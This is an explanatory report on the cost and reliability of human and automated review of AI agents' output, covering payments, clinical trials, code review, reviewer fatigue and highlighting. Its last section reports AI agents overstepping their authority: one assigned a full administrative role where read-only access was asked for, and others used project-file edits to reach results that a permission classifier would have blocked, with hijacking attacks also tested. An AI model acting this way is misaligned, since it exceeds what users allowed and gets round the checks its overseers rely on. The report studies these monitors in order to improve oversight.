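Suppose an error in a payment's account number costs $2,000, and an error in any of its eleven other fields costs $20. Checking all twelve fields costs $4 and saves $9.99 on average, which leaves the company $5.99 better off per payment. Checking only the account number costs $0.33 and saves $9, which leaves it $8.67 better off. A company that compares full checking only with no checking will conclude that full checking pays, and will miss the better option.

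This calculation treats each check as a separate job, which exaggerates the cost of a fuller review. Once the employee has opened the supplier register to look up the account number, comparing the bank code may take only five more seconds. That costs about $0.08, which makes even a $20 field barely worth checking. A check against the wrong source, like the one many bank customers made in Haupert and Gabert's study, is never worth its cost.

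### Hundreds of outputs a day

If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each of a payment's twelve fields, checking the payment takes four minutes. A company whose agent prepares 300 payments a day would need 20 hours of checking each day.

Suppose one employee does the reviewing and can compare fields carefully for two hours a day, which is enough time to check 360 of the 3,600 fields. If each payment has one $2,000 field (the account number), three $200 fields and eight $20 fields, then under the rule, 1,200 fields should be checked. The employee can check all 300 account numbers but only 60 of the 900 $200 fields. The 33 cents in wages therefore understates the real cost of a check, which is the value of the next-best check the employee has no time for.

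Hiring more reviewers would make sense at these prices, if the company can find people who know its suppliers. Asking the same employee to work faster could reduce the savings. Suppose that doubling the number of checks to 720 lowers the detection rate from 90% to 60% on every field. The 360 careful checks would save $2,754 a day, while the 720 hurried ones would save only $2,052, because the employee would miss more wrong account numbers. These figures are invented, but such a decline is plausible, since Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

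*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) divides the work on each output into triage (finding out what kind of statement it contains), judgement and response. It argues that a more accurate model reduces only the effort spent on judgement, largely because reviewers check less. Someone still has to act on every output the reviewers accept. The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not measure the effort each stage takes, but it suggests that better agents will save reviewers less time than their error rates imply.

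### How long to keep looking

When reviewers read a report for mistakes, they also have to decide when to stop, because the task has no fixed end point like the last digit in a comparison of two account numbers.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a model from the theory of searching for hidden objects. If a mistake takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

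1 − e^(−V/κ)

With κ at five minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of mistakes in the first five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. The reviewer should stop when the chance that an unfound mistake remains has fallen to κ / (c − R), where c is the minutes of work lost to a missed mistake and R is the minutes it takes to repair a mistake. If a missed mistake wastes ten hours of work and a repair takes ten minutes, that threshold is 5 / 590, or about 0.85%.

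| Share of drafts with a mistake | Best checking time | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

In this model, a better agent makes the work faster but no more accurate until it is good enough to go unchecked. Until then, the reviewer offsets the agent's improvement by reviewing for less time. Making mistakes easier to find does improve accuracy, because it lowers the threshold. Lijo found that accuracy drifts as the agent improves if the search curve has a different shape from the one assumed here.

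The model also estimates how much time a reviewer loses by trusting an agent too much or too little. A reviewer who believes that mistakes are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per draft but, if the true rate is above about 8.5%, loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra missed mistakes are counted. A reviewer who believes that mistakes are ten times more common than they are loses only about 7 minutes, so it is safer to err towards distrust. To justify not checking at all, a company would need evidence that the error rate is below the threshold, which in the example takes 352 fully checked drafts in a row without a mistake.

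Lijo, an independent researcher, tested an AI reviewer that compared briefs with company filings. When it was told an error rate ten times lower than the real one, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment did not test people, who may respond to a stated error rate less strictly than a model that has the costs in its instructions.

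### Checking partway through a task

When an agent works through many steps, a reviewer can also save time by checking before it finishes. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people use three commercial agents for jobs such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Their checking and correction had four stages. They checked whether the result looked right, went back through the steps to diagnose the error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the work. All 40 trials reached the first stage, 35 reached the second and 33 the third. In five trials, participants failed to identify an error that was there.

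In a common error, the agent's record did not match its actions. In one travel booking, the log recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check, but one remarked that if they had to check every step they would rather do the job themselves. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a model that chooses when to ask. It assumes that each step has a known chance of success and that one wrong step spoils everything after it. For each possible checkpoint, the model adds up:

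- the time to confirm the work so far
- if all is well, the expected time for the rest of the task
- if something is wrong, the expected time to find the first error, correct it, redo the affected steps and finish

The model works backwards from the last step and picks the checkpoints with the lowest total. In one five-step example, the first two steps each succeed 70% of the time and the later ones 85% or 90%. Once the user has verified step 1, the model schedules checks after steps 2 and 3, and the agent then runs to the end.

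The shopping task in the experiment had eight steps of about 20 seconds each. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the user finds it at the end, the agent must redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user checks after step 4 instead, the agent must redo only three, which takes 60 seconds. If the mistake is at step 8, the check after step 4 adds time without saving any.

Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and a cooking game, both with the model's checkpoints and with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. They reduced it by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference.

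Most of the time saved was probably waiting time. The agent's work took 78% of the average task, while confirming took 13% and diagnosing 9%. The checkpoints reduced redoing by 22% and diagnosis by 17%, but people spent more time confirming. The benefit could be much smaller for someone who does other work while the agent runs, and each checkpoint would interrupt them. The agent also made a mistake in six of each participant's seven tasks, compared with about two-thirds of tasks implied by the success rates in the model. Early checks are more useful when the error rate is higher.

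The model assumes that every check is perfect and that the agent can redo any mistake. But a reviewer can miss that a payment is going to the wrong account, and redoing the task doesn't recover the money. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. Applying the rule at the start of this section to an irreversible payment would lead to the same recommendation, unless errors were extremely rare.

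### Typing the data twice

Research on data entry has directly compared a quick check with a slower one, though it studied people checking forms, not the work of AI agents. In visual checking, someone reads the entered values against the original. In double entry, someone types everything a second time, and software marks where the two versions differ.

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to enter 30 data sheets each, using double entry, visual checking or a single entry with no check. Visual checking left about thirty times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than no check. Two-thirds of the visual checkers got a wrong value for a common measure of a questionnaire's reliability. Almost none of the errors were blank or outside the permitted range, so simple software checks would have missed nearly all of them.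 Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the accuracy and speed of four data-checking methods*, again found double entry more accurate than visual checking, and also more accurate than reading the values aloud.

Double entry costs more because someone has to type every value again and resolve the mismatches, but a slower check can still save more money overall. Suppose a visual comparison takes 20 seconds and catches half of the errors, while retyping takes 40 seconds and catches 95%. For the $2,000 account number, retyping costs an extra $0.33 and saves an extra $4.50. For a $20 field, neither check is worth the time.

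The advantage comes from having software do the comparison, as with the German bank devices. An employee could retype the account number from the supplier register, not from an invoice that might be forged, before seeing the agent's version.

### Comparing every value with the patient's file

Clinical trials have used full-field verification on a much larger scale, though again on records kept by people rather than an agent's output. In source data verification, a monitor compares the values in the trial's database with the patient's medical file. For years, many drug companies checked every value this way. Funning and colleagues (2009) surveyed drug companies in Sweden and put the cost at about a quarter of a trial's budget.

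In *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, Sheetz and colleagues (2014) examined records from 1,168 trials. Trial staff had changed 3.7% of the values after first entering them. Source data verification led to changes in 1.1% of all values. In a hypothetical trial with a $20 million budget and a million recorded values, this verification would cost $5 million and produce 11,000 corrections, or about $450 per correction.

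Whether $450 is too much depends on what the corrections were. A wrong dose or a missing side effect could change the conclusions of a trial, but a misspelled drug name probably wouldn't. The 1.1% also excludes errors that the monitors missed. Sheetz and colleagues concluded that checking everything has limited value. They were writing for TransCelerate, an association of drug companies that had developed a cheaper, more targeted approach.

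*Impact of source data verification on data quality in clinical trials* (Andersen et al., 2015) compared full and partial verification within three large trials. About 0.3% of values were wrong after full verification and about 0.5% after partial verification. Full verification therefore removed a substantial share of the few errors that partial verification left. The monitors' checks made a measurable difference, unlike the students' visual checks.

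The drug regulators' international council adopted the current guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), in January 2025. Under the guideline, companies should match the amount and type of monitoring to the risks of the trial, and they don't have to verify every value by default.

The comparison between trials and payments is limited. A few random errors may barely affect a trial's main result, because it is an average over many patients, whereas each payment depends on its own account number being correct. Deciding which fields matter before anyone starts checking is the part of the trial guidance that carries over to payments.

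### Review time and an agent's savings

To find out whether an agent saves time, a company has to add the time spent on review and any repeated work to the agent's own time. Lijo compares two analysts who use the same model to write a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other approves it after six minutes, which looks better on time alone but leaves both errors in the brief.

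Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, made this calculation for OpenAI's models on 220 professional tasks. The tasks took experts an average of 404 minutes by hand, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109. If the review finds the attempt inadequate, the expert does the whole task again. The expected time is therefore

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R is the review time, H is the time by hand, and w is the chance that the model's work is good enough. They took w from how often other experts preferred the model's work to a human expert's. Their averages produce one case in which checking cancels the saving and one in which it doesn't:

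| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's time | 1.2 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Review | 109 minutes | 109 minutes |
| Chance of having to redo the task | 87.5% | 61% |
| Average time spent redoing | 354 minutes | 246 minutes |
| Total | 464 minutes | 360 minutes |
| By hand | 404 minutes | 404 minutes |

With GPT-4o, the expert would save 49 minutes per task after redoing the failures, but the review takes 109 minutes, so the expert loses an hour. With GPT-5, the expert saves 44 minutes per task after both review and redoing. GPT-5 is 1.12 times as fast as a person when that time is counted, though it would appear to be 90 times as fast if it were left out.

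The GPT-5 result depends on how thorough the review is. The graders ranked pieces of work, which may take less time than comparing every figure with its source. If full checking took more than about 153 minutes, it would also cancel GPT-5's saving.

In another respect, the calculation underestimates the time the models save, because it assumes the expert redoes the whole task whenever the model's work wasn't better than a human expert's, even if it was usable. When other experts graded GPT-5's failures, only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If experts redid only that share of the failures, the average time would fall to about 185 minutes, less than half the time the work takes by hand.

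Both models are old, and work from newer ones would need less redoing. But as Lijo points out, even a model that never failed could be at most about 3.6 times as fast as a person unless the 109-minute review were shortened or skipped.

Checking takes longer relative to the task when the task is shorter and hard to check. In the Magentic-UI studies, reviewing an answer took about as long as participants expected the task itself to take. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* quotes Patrick Hall of George Washington University on a hypothetical agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes, which a person then needs 11 hours to verify. Hall suspects that companies have a commercial reason to report the three minutes and leave out the 11 hours.

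### A company that doubled its output

Agents can produce more work than reviewers can handle. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

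The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Combining these figures gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company had before:

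| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore did more commented reviews than before, even though a smaller share of the code received one. Per reviewer, commented reviews hardly changed, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines. In the study described earlier, Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend in public projects over a similar period, so a fall in human review isn't inevitable.

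Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. That interval includes waiting time, so it is too crude to measure how long checking takes.

The thinner review had no visible effect on quality. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. Reviewers may have skipped the checks that were least worth making. But He and colleagues say these measures miss many defects and would not reveal gradual damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. The company had no limits on its AI spending, so its gain in output may be larger than most firms could expect.

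### Fatigue

Estimating the cost of review from hourly wages leaves out how tiring the work is. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 83% said that agents reduced their workload, but 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. Half of the respondents reported a lower workload and also rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, so agents can evidently reduce total work while adding more of the tiring kind.

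Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that burden from behaviour. According to CHI 2026 map's review of their paper, *When Help Hurts*, 60 participants worked on three Python tasks without AI and with three kinds of assistant, all based on the same model. The researchers built an index of "verification load" from failed runs, rewritten code, pauses, switches between activities and the time until the program first compiled. AI help lowered the workload, made people faster and improved their code. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and verification load explained part of the rise.

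The index is an indirect measure, because people also pause and rewrite code when they are working out what to do. The tasks were short and had clear right answers. Reviewing a large change that somebody else requested could be more tiring, or less tiring for a reviewer who knows the code well.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports a less favourable result for tasks in which people had to understand existing code. AI assistance increased their measured workload, regardless of their experience or the size of the code. The paper suggests this happened because people still had to understand the code and also had to compare the AI's account of it with their own. The two studies may differ because an assistant that writes code saves some typing and planning, which can offset the work of checking, whereas someone who only has to understand code has less work to hand over.

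The strain extends beyond programmers. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States and linked intensive oversight of AI to difficulty focusing and slower decisions. A survey can't show that the oversight caused either problem, but both would make a reviewer worse at checking.

People can respond to this strain by checking less. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice. Most said they spent less time on development overall, but reviewing was the only one of six tasks with no reported reduction. Some described a growing burden of checking whether code was correct, secure and maintainable. Another participant recalled being "a lot more cautious" six months earlier and doing much more fact-checking.

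## Trials of ways to get skipped fields checked

The simplest way to get a skipped field checked is to draw attention to it. An agent that is unsure of an account number could highlight it, and the employee would probably look it up. But the highlighting might also affect whether the employee checks the other fields. Much of the evidence comes from people who used software to help them search landscapes or X-rays, which is a different job from approving an agent's work.

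### Marks that help and marks that distract

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), 16 people searched a virtual landscape for tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, but never towards a soldier. One trial in ten also contained a nuclear device, which had no arrow. The researchers told participants that reporting the device took priority over everything else, and made it contrast more strongly with the terrain than the other targets did.

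The arrows helped people find the targets they pointed to, but drew attention away from the device, even though it was more important, easier to see and always close to a tank or a soldier. A highlighted cost centre could similarly draw a reviewer's attention away from an unmarked account number next to it.

Marks seem less likely to make people miss unmarked items when people know the marks can be wrong. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that people detected more of the unexpected targets when the cues were only partly reliable. The related *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001) tested 16 military personnel, with partly reliable cues that were right 75% of the time. People who have seen a cue fail may keep looking elsewhere. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024), which used newer displays, again found that useful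 cues made people worse at finding targets that had no cue.

For decades, radiologists have used software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues studied what happens when this software fails. They had 20 trained readers judge 60 cases with the software, and another 19 readers judge the same cases without it. Thirty of the cases had cancer, many of them chosen because the software had missed it.

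| What the software did | Cancers recalled by readers with its marks | Cancers recalled by readers without them |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |

The difference in the top row may be due to chance, so this experiment isn't evidence that correct marks helped. The largest drop in recalls was for cancers with no marks. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. When those six are excluded, the pattern is the same, and readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

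Alberdi and colleagues added the group without software only after the first group did surprisingly badly, so they couldn't assign readers at random, which weakens the comparison. The software also failed far more often than usual, missing two-thirds of the cancers. In an earlier trial of 50 readers, which included all 20 readers here, it missed roughly 30%, and its marks made no significant difference to average accuracy.

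Many readers didn't notice that the software had become worse. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire, and four of those thought it had missed the same share of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than before, because there were fewer distracting ones. Employees could likewise rely on an agent's highlights without noticing that an update had changed their quality.

Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed cancers. Readers may have searched unmarked X-rays less thoroughly, which would lower c in the terms used earlier. Or they may have seen something doubtful and taken the lack of a mark as a sign that it was harmless, which would lower d. A designer who assumes that highlights only affect where people look would overlook the second explanation.

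Correct marks can help reviewers find more problems, but marking can also lead to more false alarms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old X-rays, including 31 from women whose cancer was discovered only after a screening had found nothing. The radiologists identified cancer in 32.2% of their readings of these 31 cases without marks and in 42.1% with them. They also recalled healthy women more often with marks, in 23.9% of readings instead of 16.9%. That is 58 more correct recalls and 118 more false ones, in a set where about a quarter of the women had cancer. Ordinary screening, where cancer is much rarer, would produce many more false recalls for each extra cancer found.

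*The message matters* summarises other experiments with the same result. Compared with working unaided, people missed fewer cancers when the software marked them correctly and more when it didn't.

### Confident errors

Whether highlighting helps depends on what share of the errors it marks. Suppose employees catch 40% of all errors without highlighting, and that with it they catch 90% of the errors in marked fields but only 10% of those in unmarked ones.

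| Share of errors in marked fields | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| 80% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 37.5% | 40% |
| 20% | 26% |

With these invented rates, highlighting does harm if it marks fewer than 37.5% of the errors.

An agent may well fail to flag its worst errors. It can flag a number on Northgate's invoice as uncertain if a digit is smudged. But when it opens the wrong supplier's record and copies a legible account number, it has no trouble reading the number, so the error appears on the form unflagged.

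Highlights can raise the overall catch rate while also increasing losses. In the earlier Northgate example, a wrong account number costs €4,860 and any other error costs €20. If the highlights covered every error except those in the account number, employees would catch 83% of all errors, up from 40%, but the expected loss per payment would rise from about €30 to €44. It would be safer to require employees to look at the account number every time, however confident the agent is, and to use highlights for the other fields.

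Marks that signal confidence carry the same risk as the absence of a mark. For example, the green ticks in the specification interface seem to have made people surer of wrong answers.

### Making the reviewer commit first

Another approach is to hold back the approve button until the reviewer has done something that a glance can't accomplish. Mitchell and colleagues propose several versions of what they call "strategic friction":

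- the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the agent's
- the reviewer decides whether and when to see the agent's output at all
- at high-stakes moments, the screen asks a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"
- the agent can't take a consequential step until the reviewer has explicitly verified it, perhaps by choosing between alternatives

Mitchell and colleagues drew these proposals from research on people and automation but did not test them on people reviewing agents. The experiments described earlier make some look more promising than others.

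The best-supported method is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. On a payment form, this amounts to double entry. The employee types a value before the agent's version appears, which also prevents anchoring on the agent's value.

Reviewers have to judge the specific value, though. In Yan's study, participants who set general rules in advance for spending and private data were no stricter when the prompts appeared.

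Asking reviewers about their assumptions could become a formality. Each of the three people who approved the Revlon payment could have answered honestly that the principal was going to the wash account, and still have approved it. A narrower question, such as which document the reviewer compared the account number with, would at least reveal when the reviewer had used the wrong source. Having reviewers choose between alternatives may not help much either, since people did poorly when they had to pick the matching key fingerprint from a list.

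The employee with 300 payments a day and two hours of careful attention could compare all 300 account numbers by eye in 100 minutes, at 20 seconds each. Retyping them all at 40 seconds each would take 200 minutes, so the employee could retype only 180 of them in the two hours. If retyping catches 95% of the errors in those 180, it catches 57% of all wrong account numbers. Retyping is therefore the better use of the two hours only if comparing by eye would catch fewer than 57%. That is plausible for tired or hurried reviewers, but a careful one might catch more by comparing.

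People may also dislike the added friction. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may like a system less if it reduces their over-reliance. Dissatisfied users can try to avoid the friction, as Claude Code users did when they switched off permission prompts. A company can make the checking step compulsory for payments, but a developer working alone can usually disable it.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose changes to how organisations arrange the work. Reviewers would take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the job without AI to keep their skills. Nobody would review output they stood to benefit from. This last rule would change common practice in software, where the developer who started an agent is often the only person to discuss its pull request. Review would also take more time, because someone who didn't request the change would have to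 learn what it is for.

One objection is that such measures are unnecessary because people will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions and asks the person to authorise them. People can also adjust their trust only if they find out when the software was wrong, and several readers in the mammography experiment were unaware of its errors.

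### Planting errors and reporting the results

Seeded errors can provide that feedback. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, suggests that companies periodically insert errors into AI output, record whether reviewers find them and share the results anonymously with the whole team. He also suggests that reviewers rate their confidence before and after checking, since high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency. Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar scheme, in which reviewers who miss an error would take a break, change tasks or be retrained.

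Seeding might work for two reasons. It makes errors more common, and radiologists missed fewer cancers when cancers were more common. It also shows people what they overlooked. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more silent defects after seeing their results halfway through, although practice may explain the improvement. Neither Anthropic's planted command nor the wrong suggestions in *To Tab or Not to Tab* tested whether seeding helps, because the researchers used them to measure reviewers rather than train them.

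The miss rates from the experiment on searching for tools give a rough idea of how much extra work this takes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 payments contain an error, and the company adds 100 dummy payments with one seeded error each. Now 110 of the 1,100 payments, or 10%, contain an error. If the miss rate falls from 30% to 16%, as it did in that experiment, reviewers check 100 more payments and miss 1.6 of the 10 real errors instead of 3.

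Catching those 1.4 extra errors takes 100 extra reviews. At four minutes per review and $60 an hour, the reviews cost $400, or about $290 per extra error. If reviewers check only the account number, which takes 20 seconds, the cost falls to about $24 per extra error. Seeding therefore looks worthwhile for expensive errors that are quick to check, provided people comparing numbers respond to rarity the same way as people searching pictures.

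Reviewers will learn from whichever errors are seeded. If every seeded error is in the amount, they will get better at checking amounts and may look at account numbers even less. Feedback such as "you missed two wrong account numbers" is more useful than "you missed two of five errors", because the reviewer then knows to open the supplier register.

Companies could also monitor reviewers without planting anything. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. A company could log, for example, whether employees open the supplier register more often for €50,000 payments than for €500 payments. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and employers could use the data to judge performance. Employees who know that the company counts look-ups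 could also open the register without reading it.

### Choosing what to check by risk or at random

A company can change which cases or fields people check instead of asking them to check more. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. In one version, staff reviewed only the cases an AI system flagged. In the other, they also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. The main assumptions were that the AI flagged 80% of detectable errors, that 80% of its flags were right, and that staff corrected 80% of the errors it flagged.

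The simulation counted how many of the jurisdictions that run the programme would reach a target.

| Assumption changed | Flagged cases only | Flagged cases plus ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags 100% of detectable errors | 21 | 27 |
| Staff correct fewer of the flagged errors | 17 | 24 |

Adding ordinary review helped in every version. It also made the result depend less on the AI, because staff could still find errors the AI had not flagged.

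The combined approach suffered more when staff failed to correct flagged errors than when the AI failed to flag them. The simulation sent flagged cases to one kind of review and unflagged cases to another, so an error that staff missed in a flagged case got no second chance. A small example shows how this works. Suppose ordinary review catches 30% of the errors in unflagged cases:

| AI flags | Staff correct | Caught through flags | Caught by ordinary review | Total |
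|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 6% | 70% |
| 60% | 80% | 48% | 12% | 60% |
| 80% | 60% | 48% | 6% | 54% |

Flags lead to the same 48% in the last two rows, but ordinary review recovers more when the flag was missing. A company could reduce this weakness by reviewing a few flagged cases a second time.

This is a simulation, and it assumes that reviewers check unflagged cases as well as they would without any AI. The mammography readers, however, seem to have become less careful when they saw no marks. If the same happened to SNAP staff, combining the two kinds of review would help less. The earlier comparison of full and partial verification in clinical trials is firmer evidence because it used real records.

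A company can also review a random sample of its unflagged payments to estimate how many errors its flags miss, as in the audits described earlier.

### Comparing every field automatically

Software can compare all twelve fields of every payment and leave the mismatches to a person. It checks the bank code as thoroughly as the amount, however many payments it has already checked. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes such a system, PAUTH, which allows an agent's action only if the user's task implies it. PAUTH also checks individual values, such as an IBAN, a transfer amount, a mailing address or a booking date. If a value deviates from the task for any reason, the system asks the user for permission.

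This works only if the correct value is available outside the agent's output. If a user writes "Pay €4,860 to this IBAN", the software can compare both values exactly. If the user writes "Pay the Northgate invoice", someone or something must first find the invoice and read it. *Beyond OAuth* recommends that the agent resolve such indirect references before it submits the task, because otherwise the system will interrupt the user. But the reference value then also comes from the agent, so the software is again comparing the payment with itself.

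The time this saves depends heavily on false alarms. If the software wrongly stops 0.4% of 300 daily payments, the employee has about one extra payment to investigate. At 32%, the employee has 96 extra payments. Two hours a day allows about 75 seconds for each, and the employee ends up clicking through the exceptions instead of reviewing them carefully. Both rates come from reports on the same automated check, described below, which judges coding actions, not payments.

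### Missing items and questions of judgement

An automatic comparison can't find something that neither the output nor the reference contains. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about legal drafts. Software or a junior lawyer can look up every case a draft cites and find any that are invented. But if the draft omits a decision that binds the court, nothing in the text shows that it is missing. The paper argues that only redoing the research can reveal the omission, and that reviewing the draft can't meet a lawyer's duty even in principle.

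Experts can catch some omissions without redoing the work, because they may remember what belongs there. Biro and colleagues planted both omissions and factual errors in replies to patients. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the doctors caught both kinds at about the same rate, only between a quarter and a third.

AI judges appear to have more trouble with omissions than with errors in the text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested them on clinical notes written by AI and tried five kinds of remedy. The researchers changed what the judge checked, how it answered, how many votes it got and the wording of its instructions, and they used software to search for better instructions. Each change altered the balance between missed omissions and false alarms, but none made the judge reliable enough to use on individual notes. The comparison with doctors is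 only suggestive, because the doctors did a different task and the researchers tested no people themselves.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) found a similar limit in software. It had three coding agents review instruction files, which tell agents how to work on a project, and compared their findings with 1,912 concerns people had raised about the same files. The agents found only 5–7% of the concerns about things a model can verify, such as outdated facts or commands that don't run. The best agent found 2.2% of the concerns in the category that depended most on judgement.

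The files' authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed, compared with 55% of those the agents caught, so the missed concerns weren't trivial. But the study measures agreement with human reviewers, so an agent would get no credit for finding a real problem that nobody else had noticed. The 5–7% figure is also a poor guide to how well agents would compare account numbers, because these agents had to decide for themselves what to look for.

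### An independent test of automatic approval

Anthropic's auto mode checks whether an action goes beyond what the user wanted, which requires more than comparing values. In one case Anthropic describes, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the attempt. The mismatch was in a single field, and the request contained the correct value.

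For AmPermBench, the test that Yan cites, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*) wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk was not. For example, a request to "delete the old test files" doesn't settle which files the agent may delete unless it says which ones count as old. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the agent's authority (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

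Auto mode allowed 36.8% of the 253 actions without sending them to the classifier, the model that makes the decision, because they were edits to files inside the project. It inspected commands closely but left most edits alone, so it had in effect an unchecked field of its own. Agents often used edits to project files to achieve what a dangerous command would have done. In clean-up tasks, where the expected command was sometimes unavailable, agents edited the file that recorded the system's state, and auto mode missed 92.9% of the unsafe actions.

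Having the classifier examine the remaining actions would not have been enough. Among the 160 actions it did examine, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

These results are far worse than the 89% that auto mode achieved on clearly dangerous commands, and also worse than an earlier figure from Anthropic, a miss rate of 17% with 0.4% false alarms. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to a harder set of tasks and do not see it as a contradiction. They describe the 17% as a result from real traffic, but *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) attributes it to 52 selected actions in which an agent had overstepped. If that is right, the figure represents about nine misses, and the true miss rate for such actions could be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

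Anthropic has since reported strengthening auto mode after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples of harmful agent behaviour. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

A second test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, provides only weak evidence that auto mode prevents attacks. None of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models without auto mode succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so there were almost no successful attacks for it to prevent.

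Both tests used deliberate attacks, which are a different problem from honest but ambiguous instructions. Better attack detection may not help with "delete the old test files", because only the user knows which files they meant. Auto mode can return a decision to the user, for instance after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session. But if it allows an ambiguous deletion, the agent deletes the files without asking the user.
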